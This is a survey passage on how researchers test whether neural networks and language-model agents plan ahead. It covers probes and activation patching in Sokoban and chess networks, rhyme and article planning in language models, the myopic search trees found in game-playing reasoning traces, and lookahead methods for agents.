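A network's behaviour can suggest that it plans, but researchers have to examine its internal activity to find out how it reached a choice. As a network processes an input, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers have searched the activations of box-pushing agents, chess networks and language models for signs of future moves or words. They usually start with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from the activations. Some then intervene by changing the activations to see whether the behaviour changes.

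### Why a probe is not enough

A probe shows only that information is present. Suppose a network plays many versions of the take/invest game from stored preferences, and always chooses *finish* after *invest*. A probe trained on its activations in S can predict *finish* one step ahead just by detecting the preference for *invest*. The network may not represent *finish* until it reaches M. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could probably predict many of its later outputs, though continuing the sequence takes no planning.

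A probe can also compute the answer itself from a copy of the input in the activations. To check for this, researchers train a second probe on the raw input. If the first probe is more accurate, the network has computed something that helps predict the future. That could be a plan, or it could be a heuristic (a rule of thumb about the current position). For example, if a chess network marks undefended pieces, a probe can predict captures more easily, even if the network never evaluates a future move.

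An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. In the take/invest game, a researcher could find the activations in S that seem to represent the 10 points for *finish* and replace them with activations from a game where *finish* gives nothing. If the network switches to *take*, it was using information about the later reward. If it still invests, the probe may have found information that the network doesn't use to choose. Copying activations from one run into another is called activation patching. Researchers can also set activations to zero, which is called ablation, or shift them in a chosen direction, which is called steering.

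A large intervention can disrupt a network's overall behavior, so experiments need controls, such as random changes. Even a well-controlled result shows only that the network's representation of a later move affects its current move. Planning in the full sense also requires the network to compare possible futures.

### Reading a route from a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Guez and colleagues gave their networks no world model or planning procedure. Each network runs its memory through the same layers several times per move, and the researchers relied on ordinary model-free training to teach it how to use the repetition. The networks solved more puzzles when they had extra time before the first move.

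In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network of the same design and measured how much eight extra thinking steps helped it as training went on. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, probably because the network was learning to solve the medium levels without the extra steps.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside the network. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. An agent can meet this definition without an explicit world model.

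The researchers trained probes to predict two things about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction is up, down, left, right or never. A probe's only input was the 32 activations that one layer of the network holds for that square, and it had just 160 parameters, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. It still made both predictions far better than a probe given the raw board.

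When the probes could also see the neighbouring squares, predictions from the raw board improved greatly, but predictions from the network's activations hardly changed. This suggests that the network had already gathered the relevant information from the surrounding squares and stored the result at each square.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some examples, the network started with a short route, then replaced it with a longer one because the short one was blocked. It extended some paths forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and worked on several at once. The researchers liken this to a bidirectional search, which starts from both ends of a route, but they base the comparison on individual examples rather than a count of how often it happens.

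Bush and colleagues could also make the agent form and carry out a different plan by changing the activations that the probes decoded as its plan. This would not happen if the activations were merely correlated with the agent's future moves. The plans also emerged at about the same time in training as the agent began to benefit from extra computation, which links the internal evidence to the behavioural test.

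### How the network builds the route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a way to read the plan without probes. Their network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations that matches the board. They identified 59 as "path channels", in which a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will later move from that square in the channel's direction.

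Some path channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others predict later moves. This lets the network store two plans for the same square. If two boxes will cross it in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second crossing until the first is over.

To test whether the channels matter, the researchers erased the information the channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The network therefore depends on plans it keeps from one step to the next.

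On a sample of 10,000 moves, they then changed the channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to. The last two rows show the results of using probes to change activations instead.

| Activations changed | Agent took the new action |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied to all squares | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Paths of boxes and agent | 88.1% |
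| Paths of boxes | 86.3% |
| Paths of agent | 53.2% |
| Box paths, found with a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent paths, found with a probe | 20.7% |

The highest rates are the weakest evidence of planning, because every agent has to represent its next action somewhere. The 88.1% for the path channels is better evidence, since these channels also contain moves many steps away. The rate for the agent's own path is low partly because those channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the sample included moves when it was pushing one. Each test measured only one action, so a success does not show that the agent would have followed the altered route to its end.

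The network's weights show how it constructs a route:

1. One set of weights detects the boxes, the agent and the targets, and activates short path segments next to them.
2. A second set extends each segment one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it cannot continue.
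3. Obstacles add negative values, which stop a segment. The extension weights then carry these negative values back along the path, which erases its last few steps and lets another route grow.
4. Where segments conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the others.

The extension weights encode how each action changes a position, so they form part of a world model, although the training was model-free. The network was trained on 10-by-10 boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying the extension weights by 1.4. The researchers found similar channels and extension weights in four other networks they trained separately.

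The difference between a heuristic and a plan is not clear-cut here. The network applies a heuristic, "continue straight until something is in the way", to one square at a time. Repeating this produces a route for the particular board and removes parts that fail, which a store of memorised solutions would not do. The evidence does not establish that the network predicts the outcomes of two complete plans and picks the better one. When segments compete, the one with the stronger activations wins, and nobody has shown that this strength measures long-run value.

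AI agents have since repeated part of this research. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), Du and Chung gave teams of six language model agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them to find out whether it forms plans, without access to the web. They divided the findings of Bush and colleagues, who included Chung, into 11 parts, and the teams recovered an average of 8.33 over three runs. The teams did better at probing than at interventions, and did not find the bidirectional search. The original paper may have been in the language models' training data, although other research systems built on the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings. The experiment supports the probing results, but adds little evidence about how the Sokoban network chooses actions.

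### Future moves in a chess network

Chess engines normally search by trying out moves, and the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero combines such a search with a neural network that suggests promising moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies that network without the search. The network takes a position as input and computes a probability for every legal move in one pass through its layers, so any look-ahead must happen within that pass.

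A heuristic could also account for good moves. A knight fork, which attacks two pieces at once, is often strong, and a network could learn to recognise its shape without considering what happens next. Jenner and colleagues therefore selected puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to judge without looking ahead.

The researchers used activation patching to find out which squares mattered. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could copy the activations for one square from a slightly altered position into the original run and measure how much the network's preference for the correct move fell. The version they studied takes only the current board as input, not the previous ones, which makes the altered positions easier to create, as *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) explains.

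Jenner and colleagues found that the squares where certain future moves would land had an unusually large effect on the network's present move. They also ablated attention heads, which pass information between squares, and trained probes that could read moves up to three half-moves ahead from the network's activations. Two of these three tests were interventions, so the evidence for look-ahead is not only correlational.

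A heuristic that treats the same squares as important, for instance because they are next to the enemy king, could still produce some of this effect. The choice of puzzles makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. The conclusion also applies only to certain positions, and patching a square does not show that the network compares different lines of play.

Even where look-ahead takes place, it may not decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the patching and ablation tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, where the network ends up giving the correct move little probability, to find out whether look-ahead had failed or had worked normally and been overridden. It concludes that learned priors, meaning general preferences from training, can override look-ahead. A network may therefore contain both look-ahead and heuristics that compete with it.

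### A model that draws only its next move

In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues trained an image generator to play chess. The model receives a picture of the board and returns the same picture with the starting square of its move tinted blue and the destination red. It was trained only to draw that one move correctly, but the researchers could partly read the next two moves from its activations.

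Their probe ranked the board's squares by how likely each was to be part of a later move. The researchers excluded squares used in earlier moves so the probe could not succeed by finding the model's own marks. The table gives the average precision on 3,679 test puzzles, where 100 means the correct squares always ranked first.

| Information given to the probe | Opponent's reply | Model's following move |
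|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Board | 32.1 | 38.0 |
| Board and correct first move | 40.9 | 41.4 |
| Activations before chess training | 39.2 | 39.0 |
| Activations after chess training | 47.8 | 47.1 |

Chess training therefore added information about later moves, but the board and the first move already accounted for most of the score. The researchers did not test whether changing these activations would change the drawn move. A heuristic remains a good explanation. The trained model may encode which pieces are under attack, and a simple probe could use that information to guess the reply but could not work it out from a plain list of pieces.

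Razlighi and colleagues removed enemy pieces from the input. Removing a piece that the model's move was going to win weakened the drawn move by 0.67, where a full mark has a strength of 1. Removing another enemy piece weakened it by 0.05. The model's choice therefore depends on relevant pieces, but this would be true whether it used a good heuristic or a plan.

Extra computation made this model's choices worse, whereas it had helped in Sokoban. The model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. It chose the best move in 62.5% of puzzles after a single step, but in only 56.0% after the usual 20. The first step produces a faint mixture of several candidate moves, in which the most likely move usually has the strongest marks. The remaining steps turn this mixture into a clear picture of one move without searching for a better one, and which move appears depends partly on the random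 noise.

The model still does well on puzzles that seem to require foresight. A conventional engine had to search at least six half-moves deep to find the answer to 462 of the test puzzles. The image model, using one step, was right on 38.3% of these, compared with 20.6% for a rule that plays a checkmate, the best capture or a check. Training can evidently give a policy some of the benefit of look-ahead even when the policy shows no sign of searching.

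A second model in the study generates a video of its move, the opponent's reply and the moves after that, so it appears to display its plan. To test whether the model uses that plan, the researchers replaced the opponent's reply in the video with either the best reply to the model's move or a weak one. The model's first move changed in only 0.8% of 1,000 puzzles. The researchers kept the original move visible, which may have made a change less likely, but the result doesn't support the idea that the model checks its move against the later moves it generates.

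The replies the model drew for its opponent were also too favorable to the model. It drew the opponent's best reply 51.4% of the time after a correct first move, but only 28.6% of the time after a wrong one. After a wrong move, the reply it drew left its own chance of winning an average of 35.9 percentage points higher than the best reply would have.

Drawing the continuation did help during training. After training on a million puzzles, the video model found the best first move 41.7% of the time if it had learned to draw the whole line, and 33.7% if it had learned to draw only the first move. A simpler task suggests why. The model had to choose between two corridors, one of which had a wall farther along. A model trained to draw the whole route chose correctly at least 99% of the time when the wall was up to eight cells away. A model trained only on the first move did no better than chance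 when the wall was five or more cells away, but it solved every test after eight times as much training. Learning to predict future steps therefore helped the model learn a far-sighted first move faster, but it didn't need to predict those steps when choosing.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model can plan openly by writing out its reasoning, but it might also choose a later word internally and write towards it. Rhyme is a convenient test of this because the last word of a line has to satisfy a condition set much earlier.

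In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "a starving rabbit". The team examined the model's features, which are patterns of activations that each respond mainly to one concept. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed the features for "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead.

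The intervention changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. This is evidence against the simplest alternative, that the model selects a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. The second candidate also suggests that the model selected between possible endings, though it does not show how.

Nainani and colleagues turned this example into a general test. They say a model plans for a later token if an earlier feature represents that token and suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token. If the feature matters only just before the later token appears, they call the process improvisation. They exclude cases where suppression produces nonsense or where the later token already appears in the prompt.

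They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but no feature passed the test. The features for "habit" influenced the output only at the last word, where the model seemed to combine features for the sound with others related to compulsion, as in "had to grab". A rhyme alone therefore doesn't show that a model planned it.

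Hanna and Ameisen use a similar definition with two conditions. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that leads up to the word. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may immediately represent "Austin" and produce it two words later. This is backward planning only if the representation of "Austin" also causes the model to write "is", which it could easily predict without knowing the answer.

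Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on 985 opening lines. The largest model wrote a second line that rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. It usually wrote most of that line with little sign of a plan. Near the end, features that detect the approaching line break caused it to retrieve the sound it had to match from the first line.

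To test this, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original sound and strengthened those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so the features affected which rhyme the models later produced. But the new second lines did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old ones. When the researchers removed the last word from each line and steered the model towards the new sound, it was equally likely to produce that rhyme after either version. The models therefore represent the sound a line should end with, but rarely choose the earlier words to lead up to it.

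### Where the rhyme is stored

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, directly compared probes and interventions in 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They used probes to predict the second rhyme from activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, the probes did much better there than at the next token. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. By the standards of earlier probing studies, all three largest models would seem to plan.

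Ma and Rui then patched activations by running each model on a line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and inserting activations from the same line ending in "fear". If the model then completed the couplet with a word such as "appear", the inserted activations had changed the rhyme. The table shows how often this happened when they replaced activations in every layer, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break after it.

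| Model | New rhyme after patching last word | New rhyme after patching line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. The other models used the earlier rhyming word directly as they wrote, even though a probe could read the rhyme from the line break. A model may copy information there as a by-product of processing the earlier text and then not use it, so a probe can detect information that plays no part in the model's choice of words.

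In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves to the line break around the 30th of its 62 layers. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads. Patching only the route through those heads changed the rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the rate they got by replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

The results rest on five pairs of lines, with 20 completions for each, so the exact rates are uncertain. A second method, steering, gave the same pattern. The experiment shows that Gemma-3-27B stores a sound at the line break and uses it later, which is forward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's terms. But it measured only the final rhyme, so it does not show that the model has selected a particular word or that it shapes the rest of the line to fit.

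### Planning a few words ahead

The evidence for backward planning is better over shorter distances. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". Larger models did better, and the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

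The researchers found features for "accountant" inside the models that were active before the article appeared. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely in sentences that needed it. In sentences where a model had failed, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Strengthening random features did not have this effect. The interventions had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", probably because "a" is more common and the models produce it by default.

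A simple heuristic that associates "accountant" with "an" could explain this. Hanna and Ameisen tested that explanation by strengthening the "accountant" features while holding all other features fixed, so that only the direct association could affect the output. The effect was much weaker, which suggests that the model uses intermediate features to determine which article the noun needs.

Alternatively, the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit. The researchers reply that the models also choose between "is" and "are" according to a number that comes later, as in "there is 1 dog left", which is less likely to be a stored phrase. However, steering with the planned word's features often produced the word but seldom the right article, so the link between word and article is not reliable.

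Nainani and colleagues found similar short plans in computer code. They tested the version of Gemma-2-2B trained to follow instructions on 60 programming tasks that it could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not classify the other 36. In one task, the model had to sort a list by the second value of each item, which has index 1 because Python counts from zero. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and left out the rule. But the instructions mention the "second value", so the feature may represent part of the task rather than a token selected for later.

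Gemma-2-2B without instruction training solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It sometimes had plans that led to wrong answers. In a task that asked for a mathematical formula, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign features produced the right answer. Finding a plan in a network therefore does not mean that the network has evaluated it well.

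Hanna and Ameisen suggest why backward planning is still rare in the models they studied. A language model first learns by predicting the next token of existing text. If it fails to prepare for a later word, the training text still supplies the correct preceding words, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning exposes a model to the results of its earlier choices, so they expect it could do more to encourage planning.

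## Do language model agents act on the consequences they foresee?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they choose an action. In a game, they often describe a possible move, the opponent's likely reply and their own answer to it. This lookahead is easier to study than planning within a single pass through a network, because anyone can read it. However, a model can describe a consequence and then choose an action that doesn't take it into account. Researchers test for this by comparing the consequences a model describes with the action it takes, and by editing the reasoning to see whether the action changes.

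### Search trees in written reasoning

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play four-in-a-row against each other. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is less common online than chess, so the models are less likely to have memorised good moves. Developers release only summaries of many models' reasoning, so the researchers could analyse only 14 models, using 9,696 complete reasoning traces.

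GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree. The first level contains the moves the model considered, the next contains the replies it expected to each one, and so on. When a person did the same for 140 traces, the two trees had the same maximum depth in 98.6% of cases and were identical in 75%.

The trees were shallow, with an average depth of 1.78 plies (a ply is one move by one player). Averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. For people playing the same game, van Opheusden and colleagues estimated 4 to 6 plies in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), with stronger players searching deeper. The comparison is loose because van Opheusden and colleagues inferred depth from the moves people made, while Chen and colleagues counted moves in the text the models wrote. A language model might also evaluate replies without writing them down.

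Models that wrote larger trees won more often. The same network, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, also won more often at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. The advantage seems to have come from breadth, the number of first moves a model considered. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for breadth, depth did not predict how often a model won.

### Which positions decide the move

To find out how the models used their trees, Chen and colleagues compared four rules for choosing a move. All four score positions with the same type of formula, which counts each player's lines of two, three or four pieces and gives credit for pieces near the centre. The researchers fitted the formula's weights to each model's actual moves.

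Suppose a model is choosing between moves A and B. Move A leads to a position that scores 5, but the worst reply the model foresees would lower the score to −3. Move B leads to a position that scores 3, and the worst reply it foresees would lower the score to 1.

- The full-tree rule scores the last position in each line and works backwards, assuming that both players choose the best move for themselves. It gives A −3 and B 1, so it prefers B.
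- The myopic rule scores only the position right after the model's own move. It gives A 5 and B 3, so it prefers A.
- The discount rule mixes the two, with a weight w on the later positions. A scores 5 − 8w and B scores 3 − 2w, so it prefers B only if w is above 1/3.
- The no-tree rule works like the myopic rule but considers every legal move, including those the model never mentioned.

Each rule predicts probabilities from the difference between the scores. In this example, the myopic rule gives A a probability of 88%, and the full-tree rule gives B a probability of 98%.

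The myopic rule here relies on a formula that gives a general estimate of how good a position is, much as a Q-learning agent relies on stored values. It can block an opponent's three-in-a-row without simulating the fourth piece, because the formula already counts the three. This differs from evaluating moves by immediate reward, which would leave an agent indifferent between nearly all moves because no move in four-in-a-row earns a reward until someone wins. The weight w sets how much the score depends on the search instead of the formula, so it is not an ordinary discount factor.

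The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models that had enough data. On turns where only one of the two rules was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best-fitting w was close to zero for every model. In contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that tree search predicted people's moves better than a myopic rule did.

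The trees were still informative, because the no-tree rule did worse than the myopic one. The moves a model mentions therefore narrow the options, and the model seems to choose among them by quickly judging the resulting positions. Models whose choices gave more weight to the opponent's threats also won more games.

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general scoring formula, in case the original one suited only shallow search. The myopic rule still fitted every model better than the full-tree rule. However, w was no longer near zero for three models, reaching 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. In the example above, a weight of 0.44 changes the choice from A to B, so later positions may affect some models' choices.

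Gaps in the trees could also have put the full-tree rule at a disadvantage. In the 140 traces checked by hand, the annotator found 800 candidate moves but only 186 replies, so at least three quarters of the candidates had no reply. The full-tree rule scores a move without a reply by the position right after it, and a move with a reply by the position after the opponent has also moved, which will often look worse. It may therefore undervalue the moves that a model examined most closely, which are probably the ones it tends to play. The check with a different formula used the same trees, so it does not rule this out.

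### Deleting parts of the reasoning

Chen and colleagues ran a more direct test, which does not depend on any scoring formula, on three models. They deleted selected paragraphs from a model's reasoning, gave the rest back to the model and made it choose a move without further reasoning. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, so that the model could not copy its earlier answer. Deleting only those paragraphs changed at most 2.1% of moves.

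The researchers then deleted everything about the chosen move and restored parts of it by depth. The table shows how often the models' moves changed.

| Change to the reasoning | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the chosen move's branch | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Restored only its shallowest paragraphs | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Also restored paragraphs about the opponent's reply | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
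| Removed the largest branch about a rejected move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The written reasoning clearly affects the choice, since removing the chosen branch changed between a third and three fifths of the moves. But the paragraphs that mention only the move itself were enough to restore nearly all the original choices, and the paragraphs about the opponent's reply added little.

This does not fully rule out an effect of deeper search, which may have influenced the verdicts the model wrote along the way. After working through several replies, for example, a model may write that a move wins by force. That sentence names only the candidate move, so it would count as shallow, and restoring it would also restore the conclusion of the deeper search. The experiment therefore shows only that the model doesn't need to reread its deep analysis when it makes its final choice.

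Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one game, and suggest several reasons why models might ignore deep search. A network may be unable to carry values back from later positions through a long text, or it may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead. Ignoring distant predictions may also be sensible if they are unreliable, just as a planner with an inaccurate world model can do better with a shorter horizon. A model that tracks the board in text can misplace a piece, which makes every later position in that line wrong. If unreliable predictions are the reason, models should use deep search more when they receive an accurate picture of each future board.

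Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) offer another explanation in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*. They found in two small models that early plans shift as the model's own text accumulates.

### Correct information, wrong action

An agent can also fail to act on what it knows about its present situation. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, in a 9-by-9 grid where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. In three cases, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked the direction in which it had chosen to move. The researchers offer these cases only as illustrations, but they also measured the problem across 3,194 decisions.

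They used probes to estimate which state the model represented itself as being in, and used its choices to estimate how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is how much value the model loses, by these estimates, when it doesn't take the best action. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the model is on a square where going right leads to a state worth 10 and going up leads to one worth 0, and a 20% chance that it is on a square where these values are reversed. Going right then has an expected value of 8 and going up has an expected value of 2, so a model that goes up has a gap of 6.

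The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But the probes identified the model's exact square less often after reasoning (13.1% of cases) than before (34.8%). Reasoning therefore seems to have made the model's actions fit its information better without making that information more precise. The size of the gap is uncertain because, even after reasoning, the estimated values predicted only 45.2% of new actions, compared with 25% for a random guess among four directions.

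Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a direction. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through, so much of the later reasoning did not affect it. Before that, when the choice changed, the model's answers about its surroundings rarely changed with it. The researchers asked six questions about the current state, and the correctness of at least one answer changed in only 14 of 682 changes of direction.

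The written reasoning still strongly influenced the model's action. When the researchers added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to it if the action it would otherwise have taken had a probability below 70%, and switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action only 9.6% of the time. The added assertion described no consequences, so a model's action can depend on its written reasoning without depending on the consequences described there.

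### Short planning or different preferences?

Choices that look short-sighted can also reflect what an agent values. An agent that takes too many fish from a shared lake may fail to consider next year's stock, give it little weight, or not care about the others who fish there. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) presents a statistical model that estimates such influences together from an agent's choices.

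The model treats discounting and limited planning as separate. The discount factor, δ, applies to every decision, while ω is the probability that the agent considers only the next step in a given decision. In the take/invest game, an agent with δ = 0.3 values *invest* at 3 points and always chooses *take*. An agent with ω = 0.3 and no discounting chooses *take* 30% of the time and *invest* otherwise.

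A researcher can tell these agents apart by changing the later reward. If *finish* gives 20 points instead of 10, the discounting agent values *invest* at 6 and switches to it, while the other agent still chooses *take* 30% of the time. The statistical model also allows for random errors and a tendency to repeat the last action.

Abels and colleagues tested three open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba in games of one to five rounds. The agents had to contribute to a common fund, prevent a shared loss or manage a shared resource, and the prompt told them how their partner would behave. A statistical model that included discounting, one-step planning and other imperfections predicted choices in new scenarios better than a version that assumed perfect planning and almost no random errors. Because the second version removes all the imperfections together, the comparison does not show how much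 of the difference comes from short-sightedness.

In separate tests with one-off choices, the models valued their own payoff and another person's about equally, but in the games they gave the partner's payoff almost no weight. Even in the last round of each game, they earned more for themselves than their one-off choices had predicted. Short planning cannot explain this, because there is nothing left to plan for in the last round.

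In the four-in-a-row analysis, the discount rule resembles δ because it gives later positions the same weight on every turn, and no rule resembles ω. A model that used deep search on one turn in five and quick judgement on the others could therefore look almost entirely myopic. The model may have searched deeply on some of the 512 turns that only the full-tree rule predicted, although others are probably coincidences. The two are hard to separate even with a suitable statistical model, and Abels and colleagues caution that different combinations of preferences and planning can explain the same choices.

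### What explicit lookahead adds

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning amounts to choosing greedily, based on how good each next step looks. They prove that the possible loss from such choices has no limit. If a scoring rule prefers one action to another, then for any number M there is an environment where following the rule earns 0 and the best policy earns at least M. One example is a version of the take/invest game in which the rule prefers *take*, but *take* gives nothing and *finish* gives M points.

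Considering more paths does not remove the problem. Beam search keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial paths. If enough bad first actions score higher than the good one, it drops the best path at the first step.

Lookahead helps because it simulates what an action leads to instead of relying on the action's score. Wang and colleagues prove that in some environments one step of lookahead finds the best policy, while choosing by scores alone earns no reward. One step is not always enough, and neither is any other fixed depth, because a designer can place the reward further away than the search reaches.

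These proofs concern the worst case and assume nothing about what the scores measure. A trained model's scores could be close to Q*, so the proofs don't show how short-sighted a particular language model is. A model can also simulate later steps in its written reasoning, as the four-in-a-row models did, so reasoning is not necessarily greedy.

Wang and colleagues tested agents that answered questions by moving through a network of linked facts. For example, to find out where a film's director was born, an agent moves from the film to the director and then to the birthplace. They compared several ways of choosing the next link, including their own method, FLARE. FLARE simulates paths three steps long, has a language model compare them, and uses the results to revalue the options for the first step. It then takes one step and plans again.

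| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error | Correct on the hardest question set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Simple lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

A trap is a first step that looks good but leads to a worse part of the network. The researchers constructed the traps, so the percentages do not show how often agents meet them in ordinary tasks. When the researchers forced the agents to take the correct first step, all the methods they compared did about equally well, which suggests that lookahead helped mainly by improving the first choice. In five of six comparisons, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using FLARE did better than the much larger GPT-4o, which chose one step at a time.

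Wang and colleagues also tested agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. ReAct, a common method that prompts a model to alternate between reasoning and acting, succeeded 61.3% of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. But an agent that was trained with reinforcement learning and reasoned before acting reached 77.4% without a separate search procedure, so training can provide much of the benefit of explicit lookahead.

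Other developers add lookahead to existing agents. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) gives a language agent a world model and varies how far ahead the agent looks. *Seer* (2026) gives research agents a simulator that predicts what a tool would return, so they can compare several options before using one.

### Long tasks and frequent correction

Although these experiments found many short-sighted choices, current agents can complete long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest was about an hour.

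The earlier results may not apply to these agents. Most of the models in the four-in-a-row study date from 2025, and the analysis left out models whose developers withhold their full reasoning. The main experiments with FLARE used even older models.

A time horizon also does not measure how far ahead an agent looks. Making similar small corrections in a thousand files could take a person many hours but needs little foresight, while a single chess move can need a lot.

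An agent could finish a long task without predicting distant consequences if it notices and repairs its mistakes. Suppose a task has 200 steps and the agent gets each one wrong 2% of the time. If any mistake ruins the task, the agent succeeds 1.8% of the time. If it repairs 95% of its mistakes, the chance of a lasting mistake falls to 0.1% per step, and it succeeds 82% of the time.

This approach suits software well because tests reveal many mistakes within seconds and version control lets an agent undo them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring. This may be because automatic tests miss design choices that cause trouble later, though missing documentation or untidy code could also lower the marks.

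Correction is less useful when mistakes are hard to detect or undo. In the fact-network experiments, agents that chose one step at a time recovered from only 5.4% of their first errors. Lookahead and correction can work together. FLARE, which replans after every step, succeeded 77.8% of the time on ALFWorld, compared with 73.5% for a similar search that committed to a whole plan.

Agents may also have learned far-sighted habits during training, such as reading code before changing it or writing tests first. These habits prevent later problems even if the agent does not predict what would go wrong in the current task.

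To measure how much an agent depends on correction, researchers could vary the feedback while keeping the task the same. In one version, tests would reveal each mistake immediately, and in the other, the agent would see the results only at the end. An agent that relies on correction should do much worse without early feedback, while one that avoids mistakes through foresight or good habits should be affected less. Making some mistakes irreversible would allow a similar comparison.

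Testing foresight requires a different task, in which an early choice has a late consequence. For example, an agent might choose a data format in its first step, and a requirement in its instructions would make one format unusable forty steps later. Researchers could run a revaluation test by changing only that requirement, using combinations of formats and requirements that are new to the agent. If the agent chooses well when the problem is five steps away but not forty, its foresight is limited, even if it can complete much longer tasks.

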